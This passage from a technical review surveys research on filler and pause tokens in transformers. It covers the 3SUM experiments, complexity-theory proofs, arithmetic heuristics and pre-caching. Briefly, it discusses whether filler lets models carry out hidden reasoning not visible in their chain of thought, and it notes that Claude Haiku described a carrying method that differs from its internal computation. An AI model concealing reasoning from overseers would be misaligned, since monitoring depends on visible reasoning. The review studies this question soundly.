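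To check whether the retrained layer was solving the problem by itself, Pfau and colleagues ran the same test on a model trained on an easier version, with ten one-digit strings, which a transformer can solve without filler. On that version, the retrained layer reached 100 percent accuracy with only 2 percent of the dots. So accuracy depended on the dots only when the task was too hard to answer immediately.

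Together with the gap in accuracy, this is good evidence of parallel computation at filler positions. It is less direct evidence that the dots added pairs, because the test did not identify which pair, if any, each dot had added. It also provides little evidence for or against the independent-heuristics hypothesis, because in the method shown in the training data, each dot carries out an exact step of a single procedure, as in Sachan's search for divisors.

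### Why the right examples were necessary

The model learned to use dots only because half of its training examples demonstrated a suitable method. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on dots alone, with 14 strings, its accuracy stayed at about 71 percent from all three sets of random starting weights, no better than when it answered immediately.

With dots alone, the training signal is very sparse. The model is trained on whether the final answer should be "True" or "False", but has no targets for what any of the 184 dots should compute. A written list of pair sums provides a target at each position. No entry in such a list depends on an earlier one, so the model can do the same work in parallel at the dots.

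A second experiment tested whether any correct chain of thought would work. This time the written reasoning was instance-adaptive, meaning each step depended on the results of earlier steps. For the list 15, 75, 22, 13, the reasoning first looks for triples whose first digits add up to zero modulo 10. It finds 15, 75 and 22, checks their second digits, and gets 5 + 5 + 2 = 12, so this triple fails. It then finds 75, 22 and 13, whose second digits add up to 10, and answers "True".

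This saves effort because most triples drop out after the first digit. But different triples pass the first check on different lists, so the same position in the written reasoning holds different kinds of steps from one list to the next. The steps follow no fixed schedule that a row of dots could copy, and the computation at one dot can't depend on the result of the dot before it.

Of nine models trained on a mixture of dots and instance-adaptive reasoning, eight did not benefit from the dots. The ninth got more than 95 percent right on lists of ten strings, but it still got 93 percent right with a tenth of the dots, so it made little use of them. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) also found that imitation was not enough for a much larger model. Finetuning Qwen3-235B on filler sequences from a model that benefits from them gave it no extra boost from filler.

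Written reasoning is usually instance-adaptive, so a model trained on ordinary text would have to develop a parallel method on its own to learn to use filler tokens.

### The numbers beneath the dots

*Understanding Hidden Computations in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Bharadwaj, December 2024) examined what a 3SUM model represents at the dots. The model had the same size and design as the one in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. Bharadwaj used the logit lens, which applies the model's final scoring step to a vector from an earlier layer. The resulting ranking of the vocabulary gives an idea of what the vector encodes.

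In the first two layers, the top-ranked tokens were mostly numbers from the strings and the intermediate calculations. Dots began to appear at the top in the third layer and dominated in the fourth. Even there, the second-ranked token was often a number from the chain of thought that the dots had replaced.

Bharadwaj then changed the program to choose the highest-ranked token that was not a dot whenever a dot ranked first. This recovered the hidden characters without reducing performance on the task, while random replacements for the dots did much worse. Bharadwaj concludes that the model does its reasoning in the early layers and overwrites it with dots in the later ones.

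The experiment shows that the vectors at the dots contain information about the problem, but not that the model used this information to reach its answer. Half of the training examples contained written reasoning instead of dots, so the model had learned to predict numbers at these positions. It could have ranked a number second just because numbers often appeared there too.

Correct answers obtained with the recovered numbers also don't show that the model would have done the same calculation over a row of dots. The program fed each chosen number back into the model, which from then on had an ordinary chain of thought to work with. A correct answer therefore shows that the model could reason in writing, as it had learned to do in training.

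This model also may not have needed the dots. Its lists had only seven strings of three digits, and Pfau and colleagues had found that a model could solve lists of six such strings without filler. Bharadwaj reports no test without dots. The written reasoning in the training data was also instance-adaptive, a kind that had failed to teach models to use filler in the earlier experiments. A more direct test would be activation patching, the swap of internal vectors that a commenter had proposed for GPT-4.

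### Two conditions for ordinary language models

Pfau and colleagues thought the large language models of early 2024 were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they saw no reason in principle why later models could not. They expected the use of filler to emerge without special training if two conditions held. First, ordinary language would have to pose enough problems of the kind that filler can help with, which they describe formally. Second, ordinary text would have to contain enough parallelizable demonstrations for a model to learn from. A multiplication table would be one example, since no entry depends on another.

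Large models later began to benefit from filler. In Greenblatt's tests for *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45 to 51 percent on a set of competition maths problems. We can't tell from these gains whether the two conditions were met. The models might have learned to use filler from parallelizable text, or found a way to use it without such demonstrations.

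## What has been proved about extra positions, 2024 to 2026

In the 3SUM experiments, a small transformer learned a task with filler that it failed to learn without it. The experiments could not show whether the model without filler was unable to represent a solution or training just never found one. Theorists distinguish expressivity, which is what a model could compute with some setting of its weights, from learnability, which is whether training finds such a setting. Most of the proofs about filler concern expressivity and use comparisons between transformers and Boolean circuits.

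### AC0 and TC0

A Boolean circuit passes a string of bits through a network of gates that each compute a simple function of their inputs. The last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from the input to the answer. Gates at the same depth can work in parallel, so depth limits the serial steps in a circuit much as the number of layers does in a transformer.

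AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates. A gate can read any number of inputs, and the number of gates must be polynomial in the input length n, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For example, checking whether a string contains two 1s in a row is in AC0. A separate AND gate checks each neighbouring pair, and one OR gate combines the results.

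TC0 also allows threshold gates, which test whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. Two layers of these gates can compute parity, which is whether a string has an odd number of 1s. Furst, Saxe and Sipser proved in 1984 that parity is not in AC0. For the string 10110, five gates in the first layer test whether there are at least one, two, three, four and five 1s, and return 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The second layer takes the alternating sum, 1 − 1 + 1 − 0 + 0 = 1, which means the number of 1s is odd.

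Complexity theorists believe that some problems with efficient solutions lie outside TC0. One is finding where a ball ends up after a long series of swaps among five cups, because each swap acts on the result of the previous ones. Another is deciding whether a path connects two points in a network.

The polynomial limit on positions rules out some parallel methods. Sachan's search for a greatest common divisor uses one position per candidate divisor. Two n-digit numbers have up to 10ⁿ candidates, so the positions needed exceed any polynomial limit as n grows.

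### The argument from nested quantifiers

William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in 2023 that TC0 circuits can simulate any transformer with a fixed number of layers, if its numerical precision grows only slowly with input length. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* extends this result to filler tokens. For example, if the circuit needs m³ gates for a text of m tokens, adding n² filler tokens to an n-token input raises the gate count to about n⁶, which is still polynomial, and leaves the depth unchanged. Polynomially many filler tokens therefore can't take a transformer beyond TC0, whereas a long enough chain of thought can.

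Filler might still help with problems inside TC0. Pfau and colleagues argue this using quantifiers, the logical terms "there exists" and "for all". The 3SUM question has three of them, one inside another:

∃i ∃j ∃k: x_i + x_j + x_k = 0

Here i, j and k are different places in the list, and each digit is summed modulo 10. Each quantifier ranges over n places, so there are n³ combinations. One layer of attention compares positions only in pairs, which gives about n² comparisons. With n³ filler tokens, each token could check one combination. In general, nᵏ filler tokens are enough for k nested quantifiers.

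For a list of 14 strings, nᵏ is 14³ = 2,744 tokens. The trained model did well with about 110 tokens because it could work through pairs instead of triples. So nᵏ tokens are enough but may be far more than necessary.

It is harder to prove that a transformer without filler can't do the same work, which Pfau and colleagues only conjecture. *Strassen Attention, Split VC Dimension and Compositionality in Transformers* (2025) proves it for a one-layer transformer on a related task, deciding whether each number in a list belongs to a triple that adds up to zero. The proof requires the model's size to grow more slowly than any positive power of the list's length, and it doesn't cover the four-layer model in the 3SUM experiments.

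### One token for each combination

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that transformers with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Before this, it was unclear whether filler would let transformers solve every problem in AC0, let alone TC0.

The 2023 result already gave TC0 as the upper limit. The proof that filler is enough to reach this limit uses a theorem from 1990, which shows that every TC0 problem can be written as a formula with the quantifiers "there exists", "for all" and "for most pairs". If the formula has k variables and the input has n tokens, the construction adds nᵏ filler tokens, one for each way of assigning input positions to the variables. The residual stream at each filler token stores which parts of the formula are true for that assignment, and the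 layers evaluate the formula from the inside out.

The list 01, 10, 73, 27 has four strings, so the 3SUM formula needs 4³ = 64 filler tokens. The token for i = 2, j = 3 and k = 4 retrieves 10, 73 and 27, which add up to 00, and stores "true". To evaluate "there exists k", each token then attends equally to the four tokens with the same i and j. For i = 2 and j = 3, one of the four tokens stores "true", so the average is 1/4, which is above the cut-off of 1/8, and the result is "true". Two more layers do the same for j and i, and the answer is then available at every token. "For all" works the same way with a cut-off of 7/8.

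Some of the filler tokens would have to attend to later ones, which an ordinary language model can't do. Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by adding another copy of the filler block for each layer, so that each copy can attend to the one before it.

The theorem is about a slightly idealised transformer with averaging hard attention, in which each head reads only the highest-scoring positions and weights them equally if they tie. Ordinary attention can approximate this for a given length of text, but the approximation breaks down as the text gets longer. The number of bits in each stored value also grows with the logarithm of the input length n. Since counting to 1,000 takes 10 bits, this is roughly what a model needs to count its input.

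The same paper proves that going beyond TC0 takes more depth. If a padded transformer repeats a block of its layers about log n times, it can decide whether a path connects two points in a network. *Looped Transformers* (2026) describes padding and repeated layers as complementary, because padding adds workspace and repeated layers add sequential depth. Changing the architecture can also raise the limit. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) proves that padded hybrid models, which combine attention with recurrent layers, can solve every problem in NC1, a class that includes the five-cup problem.

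### One token for each gate

London and Kanade, in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, use a more direct construction. They give every gate and every wire of a circuit its own pause token and store the wiring in the vectors that encode position. Two transformer layers simulate one circuit layer. The first copies the gates' values to the wires, and the second adds up the values arriving at each new gate. The feedforward network turns each sum into a 0 or a 1.

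A padded transformer's numerical precision determines which circuits it can simulate. If the precision grows with the logarithm of the input length, padded transformers match TC0. If it stays constant, they match AC0, because a fixed number of bits can't store an exact count that grows with the input.

The word "strictly" in the paper's title applies to constant precision. Without pauses, a circuit with at most nᴷ gates can simulate the transformer, for some fixed K. AC0 contains functions that need more gates than that, so the transformer can't compute them without pauses. This proof applies when each input length can have its own arbitrarily chosen weights. If one simple procedure has to generate the weights for every length, London and Kanade prove a gap only for a fixed number of layers, and only with more than polynomially many pauses. The proof also doesn't show that any particular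 practical task needs the extra tokens.

No one has proved that pauses add anything when a model has logarithmic precision. A proof would require better lower bounds on the size of TC0 circuits, a long-standing open problem.

Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, show that these results don't depend much on the details of the model. With polynomially many filler tokens, ordinary attention and averaging hard attention have the same power, and a longer residual vector adds nothing once the model can distinguish all its positions. Only precision and depth affect the model's power. They conjecture that, at both levels of precision, models of realistic size are weaker without filler.

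These theorems are compatible with the independent-heuristics hypothesis. If each heuristic is a shallow circuit, a padded transformer could run hundreds in parallel and use a threshold gate to combine their outputs by vote. But the theorems also allow exact methods such as the 3SUM procedure, so they give no reason to expect heuristics in particular.

### What training can find

London and Kanade also trained two-layer transformers to compute the parity of 20 to 300 bits. Models trained only on the final answer did no better than chance at any length, with or without pauses. They then added hints, which are extra training targets at the earlier positions. With n pauses, the hints were the n threshold tests from the two-layer circuit for parity. Without pauses, no position before the last can attend to the whole string, so each hint was the parity of the bits read so far.

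The accuracy of the model without pauses had fallen to chance by the time inputs reached 100 bits. A model whose positions could attend in both directions, trained on the threshold hints, stayed nearly perfect up to about 200 bits, and the model with pauses did better than both. The model without pauses may have done poorly partly because it was trained on running parities, which are a serial target. Comparing the model with pauses to the two-way model is fairer because both used the same kind of hint. This comparison suggests that separate positions for intermediate results make the task easier to learn, even when the question's positions can already attend to the whole question.

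Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, prove a theorem about learning. The task is to compute the parity of a secret subset of k bits out of n. In their experiment, k is 16 and n is 30, so there are about 145 million possible subsets. A guessed subset that is wrong by even one bit gives the correct parity only half the time, so the result doesn't show that the guess was close. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki proved in 2024 that training on polynomially many examples, with polynomially many updates, can't do meaningfully better than guessing if it uses only final answers and slightly inexact gradients.

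Written steps remove the difficulty because they break the parity into pairs. Sixteen bits give eight pair parities, then four, two and one, or 15 results in total. Huang and colleagues start training with all 15 written out, then replace the first 8 with blank tokens, then the first 12, then the first 14, leaving only the final answer to predict. They prove that a transformer with log₂ k layers can learn the task this way from polynomially many examples. After training, it computes the missing results at the blank positions in a single forward pass, one level of pairs per layer. In the experiment, a four-layer model reached 100 percent accuracy, and each blank position attended to the correct two inputs.

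To make the proof tractable, Huang and colleagues train only the attention weights and round them to whole numbers. They replace the feedforward network with a fixed function and specify in advance which positions each layer updates. This builds in the levels of the calculation, so training only has to find which inputs to combine. Applying the method to a language model would also require a way to divide ordinary reasoning into suitable stages.

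The theorem fits the 3SUM experiments, where models learned to use dots only if they also trained on written steps that could run in parallel. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks in which a machine updates its state with each symbol it reads. Four-layer transformers trained only on final answers could not learn to predict the state after 15, 20 or 25 steps. They succeeded when training started with written steps and gradually removed them, and in some cases one layer was enough.

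### The dispute over serial tasks

Some of those tasks, such as addition modulo n, can be done in parallel even though they look serial. A person might keep a running total through 25 steps, but the order doesn't matter, so attention can combine all the numbers at once. The difference between tasks that look serial and tasks that are serial is central to the dispute over *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning*.

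The post retracts an earlier reading of the 3SUM results as a sign that models might be able to carry out long reasoning in secret. It argues that filler only makes a model's fixed number of layers wider, while a chain of thought in effect adds layers. Because filler allows parallel but not sequential reasoning, the post takes the 3SUM results as evidence against long hidden reasoning. It also notes that the model needed hand-designed training examples just to learn one parallel task.

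The main reply is that filler can still help with some serial problems despite the limit on depth. Suppose a model has 12 layers and a problem has four dependent steps, each of which takes four layers when computed at one position. The model would need 16 layers, so it fails. If sharing each step among many positions cuts it to three layers, all four steps fit into 12. Even on this view, sharing steps isn't enough if the shortest possible chain has more steps than the model has layers and no layer can do two steps at once.

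London and Kanade prove a version of that exception for constant precision. For any number of layers, there are functions that a model of that depth can't compute even with polynomially many pause tokens, but that a deeper model can. So extra positions can't replace depth in general, although they may on a particular problem.

The post itself mentions the other way round the limit, which is to compute every branch and discard most of them. Suppose a ball starts under cup 1 of five, and the swaps are 1 with 2, 2 with 4, 4 with 5, and 3 with 5. Followed one at a time, the ball goes to cup 2, then 4, then 5, then 3. A parallel method can work on both halves of the sequence at once. The first two swaps take the ball to cup 4. Meanwhile, other positions work out where the last two swaps would take a ball from each possible cup:

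| Cup after two swaps | Cup after four swaps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The model then uses the row for cup 4, which gives cup 3, and discards the other four rows. This takes three rounds instead of four, because the two halves run in parallel for two rounds and the selection takes one more.

The number of rounds saved grows with the length of the sequence. Each swap is a table with five rows, and two neighbouring tables can be merged into one. Sixteen swaps become eight tables, then four, two and one. This takes 15 merges with five lookups each, or 75 lookups in 4 rounds, while applying the swaps one at a time takes 16 lookups in 16 rounds. Every merged table still has only five rows, so the number of branches stays the same. If the intermediate result could be any four-digit number, though, each table would need 10,000 rows.

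Theorists place this kind of problem outside TC0 because the number of rounds grows with the length of the sequence. But it grows so slowly that a fixed limit on depth may not matter in practice. If one merge took three layers, a 60-layer model would have room for 20 rounds, in principle enough for about a million swaps. So a higher score with filler on a task that looks serial is consistent with that limit.

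Models may already use this approach at the token positions of the question. A commenter on the same post gives the example of a list of capital cities followed by a request for the country of the second one. The model can look up every country as it reads the list, then select the one requested. The commenter expects a model to do much worse if it has to order capitals by the size of their countries and give the 23rd without writing out the list, even though this takes few serial steps. The text of that question contains no city names for the model to work on in parallel.

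### From possible weights to trained models

The expressivity theorems show that suitable weights exist, and their proofs choose those weights by hand. London and Kanade put the plan of a particular circuit into the position vectors, whereas a pretrained model uses the same position information for every task. The proofs also use unrealistic numbers of tokens. For a 50-token question and a three-variable formula, Merrill and Sabharwal's construction needs 125,000 filler tokens for each copy of the block. Svete and colleagues point out that existing proofs don't establish the minimum number of tokens for a given problem, and they make no claims about learning.

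The results on learning depend on training that ordinary models don't get. Huang's theorem applies to training with intermediate targets that match the parallel structure of the task and are removed in a planned order. London and Kanade note that training data for reasoning is mostly sequential steps, so they expect models to write out meaningful reasoning by default.

Pretrained models differ in what they can do with filler. *Reading Between the Dots* reports that Qwen 3 480B improved from 43 to 47 percent on a letter-position task but did not improve on addition, while some models of similar size improved on more tasks. Expressivity theorems can't explain these differences because they apply to the architecture, not to the weights a particular training run produced.

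## 2024 and 2025: evidence that models hold many heuristics

The independent-heuristics hypothesis, which Sachan proposed in 2023, requires trained models to contain many heuristics. Researchers have since found many by looking inside models as they do arithmetic and recall facts.

### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues studied four language models that had no special training in arithmetic. They focused on Llama3-8B, a 32-layer model from Meta. Each prompt had four tokens, such as "226", "−", "68" and "=", and the model had to give the answer as the next token.

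They used activation patching, which replaces internal vectors with ones from a different sum, to find the parts of the model that affected the answer, and then to find the individual neurons in its feedforward networks that did so. A neuron responds to some pattern in the residual stream and, when active, adds a fixed vector to it. For each of the four operations, 200 neurons per layer from the middle layers onwards, or about 1.5 percent, were enough to do the arithmetic, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation.

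Nikankin and colleagues then tested whether each neuron followed a simple rule. For a rule that applied to 1,000 prompts, for example, they took the 1,000 prompts that activated the neuron most and counted a match if at least 60 percent of them fitted the rule. For neurons that seemed to promote answers directly, they also considered which numbers the neuron's output favoured. They matched 91 percent of the neurons to at least one rule.

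| Kind of rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Range | The result is between 150 and 180 |
| Remainder | The first number leaves 2 when divided by 5 |
| Digit pattern | The tens digit of the result is 6 |
| Identical numbers | Both numbers are the same, so a subtraction gives 0 |
| Several results (division only) | The answer is 4, 5 or 7 |

For 226 − 68, one neuron in layer 24 responds because the result is between 150 and 180. It can do so by combining the rough sizes of the two numbers, before any part of the model has the exact answer. This raises the score of 158, but also the scores of its neighbours. Suppose a second neuron favours results that end in 8, a third favours results that leave 2 when divided by 3, and each adds one point:

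| Candidate | Between 150 and 180 | Ends in 8 | Leaves 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 168 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 155 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 458 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

No rule identifies the answer by itself, but 158 gets the highest total. The real model adds up many more contributions of different strengths.

To test whether the model relied on these rules, Nikankin and colleagues switched off all the neurons that followed one rule. Accuracy fell by an average of 29 points, from about 95 percent, on prompts where that rule applied, and by less on other prompts. The model could often still answer correctly because other rules favoured the right number. Switching off neurons from several rules that applied to the same prompt did more damage. In Pythia-6.9B, an older model, removing 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero.

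This is strong evidence that the neurons matter, but weaker evidence that the rules fully describe them. The researchers chose the rules by looking at activation patterns, and a neuron with a 60 percent match to a rule could also do something else. They also note that models that split numbers into single digits might work differently.

### Rough size and last digit

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a clearer division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They approximated the model's neurons with 30 million features that are easier to interpret, traced how the features affected one another, and tested the results by altering features in the original model.

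Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two parallel paths. One estimates the size of the sum and produces a feature for "the sum is near 92". The other uses the last digits, and a feature for "6 plus 9" leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. When asked how it got the answer, Haiku described the standard method of carrying the 1.

These paths are complementary, because more copies of the last-digit path would still leave the tens digit undetermined. *Understanding Addition In Transformers* (2023) describes a similar split in a one-layer transformer trained only to add, which handles different digits in separate, parallel streams.

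The "6 plus 9" feature also works outside arithmetic exercises. It was active in an academic citation where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of a journal. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the first volume, gives 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

In another example, Haiku completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas by going from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and also used a shortcut that skipped Texas. On medical questions, it seemed to use many heuristics in parallel, some less clinically sound than others. Lindsey and colleagues stress that they chose these examples from their successes. Their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

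### Several mechanisms for one fact

Models also seem to recall facts by adding up partial evidence. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined a small set of factual prompts and found several mechanisms, none of which was sufficient alone. If a model is asked which country the Colosseum is in, for example, one mechanism might favour words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Rome" and "Italy", while another favours names of countries, so "Italy" gets support from both. The combined contributions were much more reliable than any one of them.

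However, later parts of a model can work against earlier ones. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied models from GPT-2 to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 and found that the final layer consistently suppressed correct predictions. The final score is therefore not simply the sum of separate contributions.

### Many rules or one algorithm

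*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) argues that three mid-sized models add numbers with a single method, called the Clock algorithm, rather than a loose collection of rules. The models represent each number as a point on a helix, which records the number's size and its position on several circles. On a circle with ten places, 36 is at 6 and 59 is at 9. Moving forward nine places from 6 gives 5, the last digit of 36 + 59.

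The interpretability company Goodfire describes a similar method in *a geometric calculator*. When the model adds 6 and 8, it computes the sum on circles with 2, 5 and 10 places in parallel, getting 0, 4 and 4. These three circles can't distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, so the model also needs information about the sum's size. Goodfire then altered the model's activations along all the circles at once to test whether the circles affect the answer.

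In *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic*, Deng and colleagues report that models learn multiplication as a series of shortcuts, starting with those that need the fewest input tokens. For example, the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the middle digits depend on many more input digits. *The Heuristics Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post, goes further and proposes that models contain only heuristics, though its author calls this a deliberately strong claim that might be false.

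A neuron that responds to results divisible by 8 fits both accounts, since it could implement a separate rule or read from one of the circles. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use repeating patterns of this kind, but consider them only part of the mechanism. In both accounts, the model computes several partial results in parallel. The accounts differ on whether those results are independent heuristics or parts of one exact method.

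### How independent the heuristics are

"Independent" could mean that the heuristics have separate inputs, separate circuits or separate errors.

The heuristics largely share their inputs. In Llama3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads that matter for all four arithmetic operations. One copies the first number to the last position, one copies the operator, and one copies the second number. Neurons in the first layer have already marked properties of each number that later heuristics use, such as being above 100 or ending in 8. If the head that copies 68 does so poorly, every heuristic that depends on 68 may become less accurate.

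The circuits for different operations are partly separate. On average, 54 percent of the neurons important for at least one of two operations are important for both. But a single neuron can implement several rules, and some neurons produce features for later neurons instead of promoting an answer. Those rules form short chains, in which one rule depends on the output of another.

There is less evidence about errors. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more neurons had rules that applied to the sums it got wrong, but those neurons together supported the right answer slightly less strongly. So the errors were not caused by a lack of heuristics.

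*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) provides some evidence that heuristics fail together. It tested three Llama models on the same calculations written as plain arithmetic, Python code and word problems. Llama-3-8B got 75 percent of the multiplications right in plain arithmetic, 97 percent in code and 65 percent in word problems, even though it used many of the same neurons across the three formats.

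They then took problems that the model got right in code or words but wrong as plain sums. For each layer, they copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. Copying the activations of randomly chosen neurons corrected almost none.

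Naganna and colleagues conclude that the failed runs used the same circuit in a different state. But the copied activations came from a run that had already found the answer, so they may have carried the answer itself. The result fits the idea that a change of format can weaken many heuristics at once, but it doesn't show how often two particular heuristics fail on the same problem.

### What fits at one position

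The independent-heuristics hypothesis also assumes that a model has more useful heuristics than it can run without extra positions. The arithmetic studies give little support to this assumption, because Nikankin and colleagues found the heuristics running together at the "=" sign, and Lindsey and colleagues measured their addition features at the same token.

In *All for One*, Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a calculation one token position could do. They gave Llama-3-8B sums of three numbers, such as 42 + 20 + 15. For the first 15 layers, they replaced each token's vector with its average over many problems that had the same token in that place, which removed any information about the other numbers. For the next two layers, the last position could read from the others. It then had to finish the calculation alone in the remaining 15 layers.

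The restricted model still solved 99.5 percent of the problems that the full model had solved. Llama could do almost all the useful work at one position, even with several available. It didn't have to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and the third at a later one.

The result was weaker on some other tasks. The restricted model kept 85 percent of the correct answers for sums of two numbers and 71 percent for products. It failed almost completely when the same sums appeared as word problems or Python code. Naganna and colleagues found that the late-layer neurons at the answer position are largely the same in all these formats, so the other positions may matter mainly for interpreting the question.

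Another difficulty is that all positions use the same weights, so an extra position only reruns heuristics the model already has. The extra run can help only if it works on different inputs or produces different errors.

In the first case, a question might require both 36 + 59 and 48 + 27. A neuron for "6 plus 9" has only one activation at each position, so it can't handle the two sums separately there. A second position could run the whole set of heuristics on the second sum. The arithmetic studies tested short expressions with a single answer, so they provide little evidence about how hard a question must be before one position is not enough.

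### Votes and averages

In the second case, several positions work on the same question and the model combines their results. The possible gain depends on how much the positions' errors overlap.

Suppose k estimators each answer a yes-or-no question correctly with probability p, and k is odd. If their errors are independent, the probability that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, over all j > k/2

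where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the k estimators. For three estimators that are each right 60 percent of the time, exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, and all three with probability 0.6³ = 0.216. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time. With 11 estimators this rises to about 75 percent, and with 101 to about 98 percent.

Shared errors reduce the gain. Suppose that on a random half of the questions, all 11 estimators give the same answer because they copy one of them. The majority is then right only 60 percent of the time on those questions, and about 68 percent of the time overall. If they copied on every question, the 11 estimators would be no more accurate than one.

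The same applies to averaging noisy numbers, which was Sachan's second guess about how filler might help. Let each of k estimates have variance s², and let each pair have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[ks² + k(k − 1)rs²] / k² = s²(r + (1 − r)/k)

However large k is, the variance can't fall below rs². The table shows how much of the original variance remains.

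| Correlation between errors | 1 estimate | 4 estimates | 16 estimates | 100 estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 6% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 63% | 53% | 51% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 93% | 91% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A correlation of 0.5 removes most of the benefit of going from 4 estimates to 100.

A transformer can combine estimates simply, because attention takes weighted averages. If the answer position attends equally to 16 filler positions, it receives the average of their value vectors. If those vectors encode scores for possible answers, the average works like a vote.

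### The internal-vote conjecture

A commenter on Redwood Research's blog has proposed that something like this vote explains why repeating the problem helps on n-hop questions, in which each step looks up something about the result of the previous step. These questions look serial, so it isn't obvious that parallel work would help. The commenter suggests that the model might make many fuzzy attempts at the whole question. Each would have only a small chance of being right, but the right answer would still be more likely than any particular wrong one.

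When there are many possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. Suppose each attempt gives the right answer 20 percent of the time and each of eight wrong answers 10 percent of the time. A single attempt would usually be wrong, but in 100 independent attempts the right answer would get about 20 votes and each wrong answer about 10.

The commenter also offers a simpler explanation, that repeats make the task more salient to the model. If so, accuracy could rise without any separate attempts or votes.

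The main problem for the voting account is explaining why attempts would differ. A forward pass normally involves no randomness, which enters only when the model picks a token from its final scores, so two positions with the same inputs would make the same mistake. Dots differ only in position, while the numbers in a count also differ in token. Repeating the problem adds more variety, but a later copy that uses an earlier result may also inherit its error.

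Such differences could produce different answers at different positions if the model is close to a tie between answers. Training could also teach a model to use them to apply different rules at different positions. But if a model fails because the question contains a difficult pair of numbers or an unfamiliar format, that difficulty is present at every position, so r would be high.

### Work done early for later tokens

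Filler positions can contribute only if a model computes something there before it is needed. In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) distinguish two ways this might happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position because it will help at a later one, even if it is useless for the immediate prediction. In breadcrumbs, whatever the model computes for the immediate prediction also happens to help later.

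To separate the two, they trained some models so that prediction errors at later positions could not change how the model computed at earlier ones. These "myopic" models can still read earlier positions, but training never rewards them for computing something there just because it will be useful later.

In an artificial task, the model sometimes had to add up the sines of the previous ten numbers. A normal model calculated each sine at the position of its number, before it was needed. In one version of the task, the normal model's error was 0.003, compared with 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. Transformers can therefore learn to pre-cache when a task requires it.

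The difference was much smaller on ordinary text. With the GPT-2 design, the prediction error was 3.28 for the normal model and 3.40 for the myopic one, compared with 5.33 for a model that could not use earlier positions. Most of the benefit of earlier positions therefore came from breadcrumbs. In Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size, which suggests that larger models pre-cache more.

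Wu and colleagues also tested filler by training small transformers to multiply numbers of up to five digits, written in reverse order with zeros at the end. Padding each number to ten digits instead of five added meaningless positions after its real digits. With the extra zeros, the normal model improved and got 99 percent of products of two five-digit numbers right, while the myopic model fell from 39 to 5 percent. Wu and colleagues suggest that the zeros made it harder for the myopic model's attention to find the relevant digits. The comparison indicates that the normal model learned to use the zeros because training rewarded computation at those positions that helped predict later tokens.

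Lindsey and colleagues studied how Haiku, a production model, writes rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", they found features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Changing these features affected the final rhyme only when the change was made at the line break. The model had stored a plan at a token that contains almost no information of its own. The researchers found such plans in about half of the poems they examined.

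*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) extended this work to individual features. Small models trained on children's stories still learned simple grammar without pre-caching, but their overall error rose from 2.53 to 3.29. In Google's Gemma 2, the features that mattered far more for later tokens than for the next one were often related to code and formal structure. But the features most useful for predicting words several tokens ahead tended to be less pre-cached, which supports the breadcrumbs account for ordinary look-ahead.

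Rofin and colleagues also identify a third route, in which a feature that training develops for one position can appear at others where it has no immediate use, because all positions share the same weights. They confirmed this in small models by using separate weights for early and late positions, which made such features weaker. Sharing weights could let a model compute at filler positions without having trained on filler. A heuristic learned for the "=" sign is available at every dot, but it can help there only if attention has brought the relevant numbers to that dot.

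## Late 2025 and early 2026: large models gain from filler without training

The 2023 tests found almost no sign that models could benefit from filler without special training. In late 2025, two studies of newer models did find a benefit.

### Small open models

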